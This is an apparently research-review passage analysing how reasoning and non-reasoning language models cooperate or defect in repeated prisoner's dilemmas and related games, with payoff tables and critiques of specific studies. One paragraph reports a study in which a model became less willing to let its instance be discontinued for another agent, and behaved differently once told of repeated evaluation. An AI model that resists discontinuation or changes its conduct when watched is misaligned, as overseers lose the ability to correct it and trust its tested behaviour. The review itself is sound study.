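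Tewolde and colleagues also repeated the prisoner's dilemma with shorter and longer histories and with other continuation probabilities. Across the five settings, the two versions of Gemini never differed by more than 0.06 points. The version with reasoning was ahead in two settings and behind in three.

This comparison has three limits. It measures payoffs rather than cooperation rates, and a model that sometimes exploited generous partners could earn as much as one that always cooperated. The switch only controls whether Gemini reasons before it answers. Both versions come from the same training, so if training for reasoning had made the model less cooperative, both would be less cooperative. Both were also given an explicit goal, which would hide the effect if reasoning reduced cooperation in 2025 mainly by changing how models interpreted an open-ended question.

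Affonso's data help a little with this last problem, because the prompts set out the rules and the history and then simply asked for a choice. Three pairs of models allow a comparison across the ten cooperation games:

| Pair | Cooperation without thinking | Cooperation with thinking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, off and on | 39.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, off and on | 28.5% | 26.5% |
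| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 31.0% | 36.6% |

Switching reasoning on or off hardly changed how much Claude and Gemini cooperated. The first two rows each compare a model with itself, over roughly 500 to 600 trials per mode, and the confidence intervals overlap almost completely for Claude and substantially for Gemini. The DeepSeek models were trained separately, and the reasoning model cooperated more. In all three pairs, reasoning raised scores on games that test how many steps ahead a player reasons about others, such as guessing two thirds of the average guess.

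Thinking also made Claude and Gemini slightly less forgiving. After an opponent defected, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 5.1 per cent of the time without thinking and 3.7 per cent with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate fell from 11.1 to 6.6 per cent. R1 was more forgiving than V3, cooperating 22.8 per cent of the time compared with 8.8 per cent.

One weakness is that the versions without thinking could still write some reasoning in their visible answers, so the comparison is between more and less reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash in *CoopEval* is the cleaner case because it had to answer without any reasoning.

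### Are the newer models far-sighted?

Models could do well in repeated games by planning, or by habitually copying the other player. Several of Tewolde and colleagues' findings seem to be evidence against planning, although some are weaker than they look.

Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma hardly changed with the probability of another round. Average payoffs were 1.86, 1.77 and 1.84 at continuation probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. A player who cared about the future might cooperate more as the probability rises, but could also reasonably cooperate at all three values, because the game's payoffs can sustain cooperation from 0.5 upwards and make it risk dominant from two thirds. It would be useful to test values below 0.5, where continued cooperation would look like habit rather than a response to future rounds.

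GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B also often defected in the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. Whether this is short-sighted depends on what they expected from the others. If δ = 0.8 and each opponent either follows grim trigger or always defects, starting with cooperation in the public goods game does at least as well as defecting when the chance that both opponents follow grim trigger is at least one in four. A player who thinks each opponent independently has a 50% chance of following grim trigger is therefore indifferent, so defecting could be ordinary caution. In the traveller's dilemma, the chance that the single opponent follows grim trigger only has to be 2 in 15, so defecting at the start is much harder to defend.

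GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o also regularly failed to cooperate in the stag hunt, which Tewolde and colleagues included for comparison. In this game, cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator even in a single round, so a short planning horizon can't explain the failure, but pessimism about the other player can. On the other hand, influencing the other players came up less often in GPT-5.2's chains of thought than in those of the other models, as one would expect from a model that neglects the effect of its moves on later rounds.

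Some models cooperate in earlier rounds but defect in a known final round, which suggests that they do take later rounds into account. A player who looked only at the current round would have no reason to wait before defecting. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54 per cent of the time in round nine and never in round ten. De Melo and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 always defected against generous partners in the last of 20 rounds, after cooperating with them for most of the game.

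### Changing partners and other arrangements

Cooperation dropped when players met a new partner each round. Tewolde and colleagues showed each player its partner's recent record, so a player who defected could expect worse treatment from later partners. The average score was 0.32, compared with 0.59 for fixed partners. It fell to 0.23 when the record also covered the partner's previous opponents and the opponents they had played. In theory, a reputation system with enough information can sustain full cooperation at a high enough δ.

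A drop by itself isn't surprising, because people also cooperate less when their partners are shuffled. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports human cooperation rates of 56.1 per cent with fixed partners and 28.5 per cent with shuffled ones. Several of the language models it tested kept cooperating at high rates with shuffled partners, which suggests they were cooperating by default more than responding to the situation. The players in *CoopEval* did respond, but they cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet. Building a good reputation therefore brought little reward, and a reputation system needs that reward to work.

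With changing partners, the models also cooperated more when the game was less likely to continue, whereas a far-sighted player would cooperate less. In the simpler version of the reputation system, average payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 1.54 at δ = 0.7 to 1.32 at δ = 0.9. The scoring could explain part of this drop, because the first round counts for about 30 per cent of the score at 0.7 and about 10 per cent at 0.9. If cooperation declines after the first round, a lower δ produces a higher score even when the models play identically.

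The two versions of Gemini differed more here than with fixed partners, but not in a consistent direction. In the prisoner's dilemma, the version without reasoning earned 0.53 points more when players could see the fuller record for two rounds back, and 0.68 more when they could see it for four. With three rounds, the version with reasoning earned 0.15 more. Chance pairings add a lot of noise to the results of these games.

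Two other arrangements worked better than repetition, even though the players met only once. With a mediator, players can hand over their decision to a public rule, for example one that cooperates if everyone delegates and defects otherwise. This scored 0.70. With a contract, players agree on payments attached to each action, which take effect only if everyone signs. This scored 0.80. The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them, and selection raised both scores to 1.00. Gemini 3 Flash did well with or without reasoning, scoring 0.87 and 0.85 with mediators and 1.06 and 1.14 with contracts. (Scores above 1 are possible because contracts can transfer points from other players.)

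### Varying the amount of reasoning

Comparing a model with reasoning on and off could miss an effect that appears only at high effort. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* tested a Gemini model at four effort settings in a prisoner's dilemma where players receive a score for how similar they are to each other. According to the study's calculation, a player should defect when similarity is below 50 per cent and cooperate when it is above. Gemini behaved much the same at all four settings, but it moved gradually from defection to cooperation as similarity rose at low effort, and switched abruptly near the 50 per cent threshold at high effort. More reasoning brought its choices closer to the calculated ones, which meant more cooperation in some cases and less in others.

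De Melo and colleagues reduced the thinking budgets of the newer models in the harmony game, where cooperating is always better. The models still did better than the older generation. This suggests that part of the improvement came from training rather than from thinking longer about each decision, although this game isn't a social dilemma.

For later models, *SCARCE* (2026) comes closest to a test of reasoning effort. It compares GPT-5.6 Luna at high and maximum reasoning in a long contest between coding agents. The extra reasoning led to a wider range of strategies, but strategies based on reputation, reciprocity or coalitions made up 0.0 per cent at both settings, so the comparison can't show whether more reasoning reduces them. The contest also isn't a standard repeated dilemma, and the comparison doesn't include a low reasoning setting.

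A search in early December 2026 found no study of repeated social dilemmas that varies reasoning effort within a model released since mid-2026. *The Memory Curse* (2026) removes the chain of thought in very long games, but it uses older models such as Llama-3.3-70B. Other recent work reports only how cooperative particular models are. In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026), GPT-5.5 cooperated in 95 per cent of decisions and GLM-4.7 in 78 per cent in a five-round prisoner's dilemma, before the researchers added agents that persistently defect.

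GPT-5.6 Sol gave a less encouraging result in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026), which also tested GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1. The models chose whether to give up resources for another agent, or to let their instance be discontinued for the other agent's benefit. When the prompt described a repeated evaluation, Sol became much less willing to do either, including in situations where it had previously agreed. The experiment used only one level of reasoning, so it can't show whether Sol would have chosen differently with less reasoning.

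## Do reasoning models defect because they look only one round ahead?

Some reasoning models sometimes defect because they look only one round ahead, but this explains less of their behaviour than its proponents suggest. The main evidence comes from Jung and colleagues, who tested five open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. One, Qwen3-8B, wrote out a calculation that covered only the current round, and it cooperated more with generous opponents after a one-sentence reminder about the total score. Several of the study's other results don't fit this explanation. Later work on a similar model suggests that it instead misjudges how its opponent will react.

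### Five small models against four fixed programs

Of the five models, Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Olmo-3-7B-Think are reasoning models, and Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B are not. Each model played 50 games against each of four computer programs. Each game was a 30-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt included the exact number of rounds and an instruction to maximise total score over the game.

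The programs come from an experiment on people by Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*. Each program looks only at the previous round and cooperates with a probability that depends on what both players did:

| Program | First round | After both cooperated | After only the model cooperated | After only the program cooperated | After both defected |
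| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong generosity | 100% | 100% | 100% | 18.2% | 36.4% |
| Mild generosity | 100% | 100% | 100% | 7.7% | 15.4% |
| Mild extortion | 0% | 85.7% | 78.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Strong extortion | 0% | 69.2% | 53.8% | 0% | 0% |

The generous programs always answer cooperation with cooperation, and sometimes forgive a defection. The extortionate ones open with a defection and never forgive. They also sometimes defect against a cooperator, so they score more than a player who cooperates with them.

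Jung and colleagues report two measures. The first is a model's cooperation rate with the generous programs minus its rate with the extortionate ones. The second is the drop in cooperation after being exploited, meaning how much less often a model cooperates after a round in which it alone cooperated than after one in which both players did.

| Model | Difference between opponent types | Drop after being exploited |
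| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think (reasoning) | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Jung and colleagues treat high values as healthy reciprocity and values near zero as a failure to adapt, which they call "passive compliance" in the non-reasoning models. On average, the reasoning models did better on these measures. The evidence for short-horizon optimisation comes instead from their chains of thought, the effect of the reminder, and their games against extortioners, which mostly ended close to mutual defection.

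### The error in Qwen3-8B's calculation

In round 3 of one game, Qwen3-8B wrote p for the probability that its opponent would cooperate, and compared the expected payoffs of its two moves:

cooperate: 3p

defect: 5p + 1(1 − p) = 4p + 1

If p is the probability that the other player cooperates, the model's expected payoff is 3p points for cooperating and 4p + 1 for defecting. The model chose to defect because 4p + 1 is larger than 3p for every p from 0 to 1. In round 14 of one game, it estimated from the history that p was about 0.5, which gave 1.5 points for cooperating and 3 for defecting, and it defected again.

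The arithmetic is correct for a single round. It fails over a whole game because it uses the same p on both sides of the comparison, although the opponent's cooperation depends on the model's earlier moves. If the opponent cooperates with probability p₁ against a player who keeps cooperating and p₂ against one who keeps defecting, the relevant comparison is between 3p₁ and 4p₂ + 1.

Against the strongly generous program, p₁ is 1. To find p₂, suppose the model defects every time. The program then cooperates with probability 0.182 if it cooperated in the last round and 0.364 if it did not, so in the long run

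p₂ = 0.182p₂ + 0.364(1 − p₂)

which gives about 0.31. Steady cooperation therefore earns 3 points a round and steady defection about 2.2. The estimate of 0.5 in round 14 would hide this difference, because an average over the whole history mixes the opponent's replies to cooperation with its replies to defection.

A longer planning horizon alone would not correct the mistake, because defection also gives the higher total over a whole game when the opponent's moves are fixed. Jung and colleagues fault the calculation both for being myopic and for treating the opponent as unresponsive.

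The calculation also can't describe most of what Qwen3-8B did. A player who compared 3p with 4p + 1 every round would have defected even after mutual cooperation. Qwen3-8B's cooperation rate after mutual cooperation was 0.93 higher than after being exploited, so it must have cooperated at least 93 per cent of the time in that situation. Its cooperation rate also differed by 0.53 between opponent types, so it must have cooperated with the generous programs in at least 53 per cent of rounds, all before it had seen any reminder.

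### What defecting costs against these opponents

The published probabilities are enough to work out the expected total over 30 rounds:

| Program | Always cooperate | Always defect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong generosity | 90.0 | 69.3 |
| Mild generosity | 90.0 | 50.3 |
| Mild extortion | 73.4 | 30.0 |
| Strong extortion | 55.0 | 30.0 |

An extortionate program never cooperates with a constant defector, which therefore gets 1 point per round. A constant cooperator does much better, even though the program exploits it. The best plan against all four programs is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which brings the total against a generous program to 92.

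A player who considers only this round and the next would cooperate with every one of these programs until the end. When the strongly generous program is about to cooperate, defecting gains 2 points at once but lowers the program's chance of cooperating in the next round from 100 to 18.2 per cent. If the model cooperates in that round, each lost percentage point lowers its expected score by 0.03 points, or about 2.45 in total. The margin is smaller against the strong extortioner. If it is about to cooperate, defecting gains 2 points and loses 0.692 × 3, or about 2.08. If it is about to defect, defecting gains 1 point and loses about 1.61.

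A player that treats generous and extortionate opponents alike and keeps cooperating after being exploited would score about 0 on both of the study's measures. Constant defection or random play can also produce a score near 0, so such a score doesn't show that Llama and Gemma played well. But a model can raise its score on the first measure by defecting more against extortioners, which lowers its total payoff.

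The measures make more sense as tests of whether a model behaves like a person. Hilbe and colleagues had 60 students play 60 rounds each, without telling them how long the game was or that their opponent was a program. The students cooperated with generous programs 67.7 per cent of the time and with extortionate ones 34.2 per cent, a difference of 0.34. Many seem to have given up money to punish unfairness. Against the strong extortioner, cooperating 10 per cent less lowered the program's earnings by about 2.9 cents a round and the student's by 1.1 cents. More than half of the students said afterwards that concern for equality had affected their decisions.

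The three reasoning models averaged 0.29, close to the students' figure. DeepSeek's 0.33 is even closer, but Qwen3-8B's 0.53 is well above it, so a higher score is not always closer to human behaviour.

A model may defect against an extortioner to punish it, but it may also defect because it can't tell the extortioner from an opponent that always defects. The extortioner defects in the first round and after any round in which the model defects. A model that never cooperates therefore sees 30 defections in a row, just as it would against an opponent that always defects, where defection is the correct response. To discover the difference, the model has to cooperate at least once while the extortioner is defecting and score 0 points for that round.

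### A one-sentence reminder about the total score

To test their explanation, Jung and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt. It warned that the best move for the current round might not produce the best total by the end. They tried this on one reasoning model and one non-reasoning model:

| Model | Difference between opponent types | Drop after being exploited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.53 → 0.80 | 0.93 → 0.91 |
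| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.12 → −0.10 | −0.28 → −0.18 |

Given a few words about the total score, Qwen3-8B kept cooperating with generous programs throughout the game, while Llama's behaviour hardly changed. This is the best evidence for the short-horizon explanation. Qwen3-8B's play improved where cooperation is most beneficial, so it was evidently able to cooperate for longer than it had before.

The study's summary table makes the effect look larger and more general than it was. It lists the reasoning group at 0.29 before the reminder and 0.80 after, but the first number is the average of three models and the second is Qwen3-8B alone. On the other measure, the table shows a rise from 0.49 to 0.91, although Qwen3-8B's own figure fell slightly. For the non-reasoning group, the reminder appears in the table to have made things worse, but Llama's scores moved slightly closer to zero.

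Olmo would have been an informative model to test. It barely distinguished between opponents, with scores of 0.02 and 0.09, and it probably defected against almost everyone, since the reasoning models' games against extortioners clustered near mutual defection. It is therefore more likely to be maximising its payoff one round at a time than Qwen3-8B, which already cooperated much of the time.

Even in Qwen3-8B, the reminder corrected only half the problem. Given the difference of 0.80, the model must have cooperated with the extortionate programs in at most 20 per cent of rounds, and its cooperation with them collapsed quickly with or without the reminder. A model that had begun to maximise its total score, and understood its opponents, would have cooperated with them too. Against these programs, always cooperating instead of always defecting would have raised its total from 30 points to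 55 or 73.

It is also unclear what the sentence changed. The goal in the original prompt was already the highest total score, so the reminder added no new goal, but it did hint that the obvious answer was wrong. A model that had assumed an unresponsive opponent might then consider how the opponent would respond, and so improve its behaviour without planning further ahead. Two control sentences would help, one saying only that the opponent may react to the model's moves, and one telling the model to check its answer again.

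### Reputation and steady cooperators

The rest of the study does not fit the short-horizon explanation well. In one set of trials, the models played a single round against a stranger with a public score from −5 to +5, based on how often the stranger had cooperated. In half of these trials, the model's choice was private. In the other half, the model was told that future opponents would see its choice and that the choice would raise or lower its own score by a point.

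A player who cares only about the current round's payoff would always defect. If p is the probability that the stranger cooperates, defecting has an expected payoff of 4p + 1 and cooperating has one of 3p, so defecting is better whatever the stranger's reputation suggests about p. The reasoning models instead cooperated with high-scoring strangers 53 percentage points more often than with low-scoring ones, compared with 37 points for the non-reasoning models. Making the choice public raised cooperation by about 12 points among the reasoning models and about 4 among the non-reasoning models.

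The reasoning models also cooperated more when they had no information about the stranger, at 60 per cent compared with 20. That comparison deserves little weight, because only 10 of the 1,010 trials were of this kind.

In another part of the study, five copies of one model played ten-round games in pairs, over and over, without knowing which copy they were facing. In some groups, a prompt told two of the five to be "resilient cooperators", who forgive occasional defections and don't defect at the end. Jung and colleagues then looked at how the three copies without that prompt behaved, compared with groups that had no resilient cooperators:

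| Model | Change in cooperation rate | Change in round of first defection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.142 | +1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +0.118 | +0.46 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | +0.009 | +0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.115 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.089 | −2.86 |

Two of the three reasoning models cooperated more when groups were more stable, while both non-reasoning models cooperated less. A model that maximised only its payoff in the current round would have defected in either kind of group. These results are hard to reconcile with the study's conclusion that reasoning models suffer from "hyper-rational myopia" and cause "rapid social collapse".

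Jung and colleagues also counted words in the models' explanations. They report that reasoning models used more words about defection, but in groups without resilient cooperators the rates were nearly identical, at 0.54 per 100 words for reasoning models and 0.55 for the others. In those groups, reasoning models used fewer words about cooperation, 0.70 per 100 compared with 1.63 for the others. Gemma accounts for all of that difference, because it used 3.18 per 100, while Llama used 0.08, fewer than any reasoning model.

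Reasoning models may also defect after thinking explicitly about the long run. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), players were told to maximise their long-term reward in a game with no fixed end, where they could give up 1 point to help another player. When players could not learn about one another's past behaviour, every reasoning model consistently defected, which is the equilibrium in that version of the game. In one chain of thought, a model mentioned the infinite horizon and the discounted total, then concluded that helping would bring "no discernible long-term gain". That conclusion was correct, and the reasoning behind it was not short-sighted.

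### Mistaking a reciprocator for a defector

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) gives a different diagnosis. It studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a larger relative of one of the models above. The model played 50 prisoner's dilemma games against each of five fixed opponents, with 30 rounds per game and the same payoffs. The prompt showed the last ten rounds, gave a 70 per cent chance of another round, and asked which action would best serve the model's "long-run interest".

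To follow the reasoning as it developed, Tirapongprasert and colleagues cut each chain of thought off after every sentence. At each point they asked the model what kind of opponent it was facing and what it would do, and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. The table compares these probabilities before any reasoning and after the full chain of thought:

| Opponent | Probability of the best move | Correctly identified opponent |
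| --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperates | 0.271 → 0.833 | 2% → 88% |
| Always defects | 0.342 → 0.936 | 91% → 96% |
| Random | 0.320 → 0.868 | 0% → 26% |
| Grim trigger | 0.407 → 0.879 | 10% → 21% |
| Tit for tat | 0.713 → 0.352 | 49% → 51% |

Reasoning improved the model's play against four opponents but halved its chance of choosing the best move against tit for tat. The high starting figure for tit for tat reflected little insight, because before reasoning the model leaned towards cooperating with nearly every opponent, and tit for tat is the only one here against which cooperating is always the best reply. Reasoning removed this default, which helped against opponents that ignore the model's moves but hurt against tit for tat, which copies them.

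The result for grim trigger looks better than it is because defecting is the best reply in every round after the model's first defection. A model can therefore make one serious mistake early on and then play correctly for the rest of the game.

Against tit for tat, the errors built up over time. As mutual defections filled the visible history, the model increasingly mistook its opponent for one that always defects. Its average belief that it was facing tit for tat fell from 0.56 in the first ten rounds to 0.43 in the last ten, and its probability of defecting rose from 0.55 to 0.73. In 94.6 per cent of the rounds that ended with the wrong identification, the model had the correct answer earlier in its chain of thought and then abandoned it.

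When the model did recognise tit for tat, it tended to cooperate, whereas a pure one-round maximiser would defect whatever it believed about the opponent. In one game against the opponent that always cooperates, the model cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23. Defecting is the right response to a player who never retaliates, but a one-round maximiser would have defected from the first round.

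A single defection against tit for tat loses very little here, because the 70 per cent chance of another round is only just above the two thirds needed to deter it. Staying in mutual defection loses much more. From that point on, defecting for the rest of the game is worth 1/0.3, or about 3.3 points, while taking 0 for one round to restore cooperation is worth 0.7 × 3/0.3, or 7 points.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues show that changes in belief tend to come before changes in the chosen move, but they didn't alter the model's beliefs to test whether its moves would change. The multiple-choice question could also have introduced the idea of tit for tat into the model's answers. The study covers one model of moderate size, distilled from a reasoning model that DeepSeek released in early 2025.

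In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) collected nearly 32,000 explanations from small OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models playing in prisoner's dilemma tournaments. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, often discussed both how long the game might last and what strategy the opponent was using.

In one match, a Gemini model noted that its opponent had defected twice and cooperated once, and that each round had a 25 per cent chance of being the last. It wrote, "I should prioritize maximizing my points in the short term", and defected. Gemini had considered future rounds but given them too little weight, since the 0.75 chance of continuing was well above the 0.5 needed to sustain cooperation with these payoffs. It had also misread its opponent, a forgiving version of tit for tat that defects only after the other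 player has done so. Gemini must therefore have provoked both of the defections that it took as a warning.

### Changing the horizon or the view of the opponent

In theory, planning too few rounds ahead and misjudging how the partner will respond are errors that interact. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) tested simulated agents that are not language models, so their planning horizon could be set exactly. Planning two rounds ahead instead of one raised cooperation with tit for tat from 47.0 to 94.7 per cent, but cooperation with the other partners did not change much. Planning further ahead can change the first move only if the agent predicts that different first moves will lead to different responses. By the same logic, a model that mistakes tit for tat for a constant defector will keep defecting however far ahead it plans.

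Language models can adopt a short or long horizon when prompted to. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had copies of Gemini Pro play two games. In one, two firms choose how much to produce, and profit per unit falls as total output rises. In the other, players bid for shares of a resource. When told to maximise the current round's payoff and ignore later rounds, the models played the one-round best response. When told to seek the highest cumulative payoff, they recognised that the game was repeated but changed their moves only slowly. When given no information about the horizon, they wavered between short-term and long-term play.

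The models cooperated when given a multi-round goal and a hint that both sides could gain. In one production game, they began at the selfish equilibrium of 5 units each and reached the cooperative level of 3.75 by round five, which raises each firm's profit from 25 to about 28.1. Near the end, one model increased its output to 4.5 and then, in the final round, to 5.25, as a far-sighted but selfish player would. However, the hint in the bidding game accounts for much of the cooperation there, since it told the models to match low bids and punish high ones.

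The closest thing to a controlled test in a language model is Kang (2026), *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*. Pairs of Qwen 3.5-27B models, with built-in reasoning switched off, played a prisoner's dilemma for at least 200 rounds. Kang compared three ways of choosing a move. In the first, the model was simply asked for its move. In the second, the model predicted the opponent's next move and chose the best response for that round. In the third, the model guessed the opponent's strategy, and a separate program simulated future rounds and picked the strategy with the highest total payoff.

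In rounds 190 to 200, pairs using the third method cooperated 99.5 per cent of the time, while pairs using the other two methods never both cooperated. The results were almost the same in four other repeated games. When the models had to learn the payoffs from noisy results, pairs using the third method still cooperated 72.7 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 0 and 15 per cent for the other two.

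These numbers are limited evidence about the models' own planning, because ordinary code did the looking ahead. In the one-round method, the model was instructed to compare outcomes for the current round, so its failure to cooperate follows almost directly from the instructions. The third method also changed two things at once, because the simulated opponents both continued into future rounds and reacted to what the player did.

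The simplest method's prompt described a cooperative strategy and told the model to expect the opponent to follow it, yet the pairs still ended up defecting. For this model, with reasoning off, a favourable description of the opponent was not enough. Kang supplied the belief and switched off the reasoning, while Tirapongprasert and colleagues left the reasoning on and let the model form its own belief. A further test could separate the two explanations by giving a reasoning model the opponent's exact rule, with and without a reminder about the total score. The rule alone should make the model cooperate if it had defected because it misjudged the opponent, whereas a model that considered only the current round would keep defecting until something made it look further ahead.

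## Is defection the right answer to the game in the prompt?

Defection is the right answer to some of these prompts, which explains some, but not all, of the evidence that reasoning models are greedy. A selfish model is right to defect in a single round, or throughout a game of known length if both players are certain of each other's rationality. In those cases, the problem is the prompt or what the experimenters expected. But even a slight doubt about the other player can make cooperation worthwhile for most of a long game. The models also react to details that shouldn't matter, so they often can't be solving the game as exactly as this defence requires.

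### What the models knew

The main studies gave their models very different information about the goal and the end of the game:

| Study | Stated goal | Information about the end | Must a selfish player always defect? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and Shirado, single decisions | None | "Future interaction" is uncertain | Yes, unless the model expects to meet the others again |
| Li and Shirado, ten rounds | None | No mention of repetition until round two, and no length | Not from round two onwards |
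| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | None | Current round number only | No |
| Jung and colleagues, 30 rounds | Highest total score | Exact number of rounds | Yes, if both players are certain of each other's rationality |
| Tewolde and colleagues | Most points for itself | 80% chance of another round | No |
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | Highest total score | 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round | Only at 75% |

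The single decisions had no later rounds, so they couldn't test planning, and the ten-round games were only slightly better. Li and Shirado hid the repetition to avoid the usual drop in cooperation before a known last round and to keep the models from relying on textbook knowledge about repeated games. From round two, the model learned the previous result and that it would play again with the same group. So o1 couldn't have planned ahead in round one, and afterwards it had to guess whether the game would continue. Li and Shirado conclude that reasoning can lead models to "prioritize immediate individual benefits under uncertainty", but much of that uncertainty came from the experiment's design.

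Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also left out any goal, so that cooperation would reflect the models' own tendencies, but their prompts still contained some hints. Each agent saw its cumulative payoff, and the printed sample history includes the agent's rank. A model that optimises for rank has a good reason to free-ride, because without sanctions a free-rider always finishes ahead of the contributors in its group. The community-project version of the prompt encouraged cooperation by adding that the agent's success depended on how well the group collaborated. That sentence, rather than the story, may be why o1-mini free-rode less in this version.

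The missing end date also affects which strategies are equilibria. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call universal free-riding the Nash equilibrium, which is right for a single round. When players don't know which round is last, full contribution can also be an equilibrium, provided they think another round is likely enough. The researchers remark that o3-mini chose its contribution in round 15 without considering end-game effects. The agent knew it was in round 15, but nothing in the printed prompts identifies that round as the last.

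*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* corrected a similar mistake. Its first version described a game of random length, between 7 and 15 rounds, and said the players knew the upper limit, but the prompts gave no such limit. The corrected version still fits the models' choices with a formula that includes the number of rounds remaining, which the players could not know.

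The audit also found a technical fault that may be more worrying for comparisons of reasoning and non-reasoning models. The software cut off replies at 1,024 tokens, so some models returned empty answers, which the program that read them silently replaced with fixed actions. In one game, where two players try to think of the same word, truncated replies from reasoning models accounted for 35.7 per cent of all recorded moves. Reasoning models write more before they answer, so a limit like this affects them most and could create a gap in cooperation that has nothing to do with strategy.

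### How certain must a player be that the other will defect?

Jung and colleagues gave their models the information needed for backward induction. The opponents were programs that respond to cooperation, but each model knew only that it had a randomly assigned co-player. If a model assumed that its co-player was perfectly rational and expected the model to be too, defecting in all 30 rounds was correct, and its mistake would have been a wrong assumption about the opponent rather than a failure to consider the future.

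Qwen3-8B's calculation also ends in defection, but the model doesn't seem to have used backward induction. It treated the opponent's next move as uncertain, whereas backward induction firmly predicts that the opponent will defect. Neither of Qwen3-8B's published calculations mentions the last round. The reminder about the total score also changed the model's play, which shouldn't happen to a player who has already solved the whole game.

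The argument for defection also assumes that each player is certain the other is rational, and it can fail if there is even slight doubt. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed this in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982). A simplified version of their model shows how little doubt is enough.

Suppose the game lasts N rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The opponent plays grim trigger with probability q and otherwise always defects. We can compare constant defection with a more patient plan, which is to cooperate until the last round, or until the opponent defects if that happens sooner, and then defect for the rest of the game.

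Against grim trigger, the two plans earn:

patient plan: 3(N − 1) + 5 = 3N + 2

constant defection: 5 + (N − 1) = N + 4

The patient plan earns 2N − 2 points more. Against an opponent who always defects, it loses 1 point in the first round and then does equally well. It is therefore the better choice when

q(2N − 2) > 1 − q, or q > 1/(2N − 1)

In a ten-round game, q only has to exceed 1 in 19, or about 5 per cent. In the 30-round game that Jung and colleagues used, it has to exceed 1 in 59, which is less than 2 per cent.

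In the main model that Kreps and his colleagues studied, one player thinks there is a small chance that the other always plays tit for tat. A rational opponent then has a reason to imitate tit for tat, because defecting would reveal that it isn't committed to that strategy, and both players would expect defection from then on. The imitation makes it safer for the first player to cooperate. Imitating stops being worthwhile only near the end, when little future cooperation is left to protect. They proved that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that depends on the payoffs and the size of that initial chance, but not on the length of the game. If the game is long enough, rational players therefore cooperate in most rounds.

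Some doubts about the opponent favour defection. Against an opponent who always cooperates, constant defection earns 5N points and the patient plan earns 3N + 2. Defection's advantage of 2N − 2 points equals the patient plan's advantage against grim trigger. A player who thinks unconditional cooperators are at least as common as grim-trigger players should therefore prefer constant defection to the patient plan. That belief is plausible when the opponents are language models, since GPT-4o contributed in nearly every single-round game. A more careful player could defect once to see how the opponent reacts, although this would permanently end cooperation with a grim-trigger player.

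### Cooperating early and defecting late

A player who follows the argument of Kreps and his co-authors cooperates for most of a long game and defects near the end. Some newer models play this way, including Gemini 3 Pro in Affonso's games and GPT-5.2 when paired with generous partners in the study by de Melo and colleagues.

The production game in the study by Yao and colleagues followed the same pattern. Strict backward induction would have kept both copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro at the selfish level of 5 units throughout, but they settled at the cooperative level of 3.75 and stayed there until near the end.

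Yao and colleagues also tested how the model would react to a betrayal by raising the opponent's output to 5.625 units, the most profitable reply to 3.75 in a single round. The model retaliated by producing 5 units. When the opponent then cut its output to 2.5, the model went back to 3.75. A player seeking only the highest profit in the next round would have produced 6.25 if it expected the opponent to stay at 2.5. The model gave up some immediate profit to return to cooperation.

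The small open-weight models behaved less regularly. Jung and colleagues tracked the round of the first defection in ten-round games between copies of the same model. They had expected steady cooperation followed by a late switch to defection, but the models often defected early or went back and forth. A player using strict backward induction would defect from round one, and a player with a small doubt about the opponent would switch late. Intermittent defection fits neither pattern, so an announced last round doesn't explain it well.

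### Changing the chance that the game ends

Changing the expected length of a game tests more directly whether a model takes the future into account. Payne and Alloui-Cros did this in tournaments in which language models played the prisoner's dilemma against each other and against simple programs. After each round, the match had a 10, 25 or 75 per cent chance of ending, and the prompt stated this figure. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, selfish players can sustain cooperation when the chance of ending is 10 or 25 per cent, but not when it is 75 per cent.

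| Cooperation rate | 10% chance of ending | 25% | 75% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63.1% | 47.3% | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80.9% | 80.2% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.2% | 76.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.6% | 87.1% | 95.7% |

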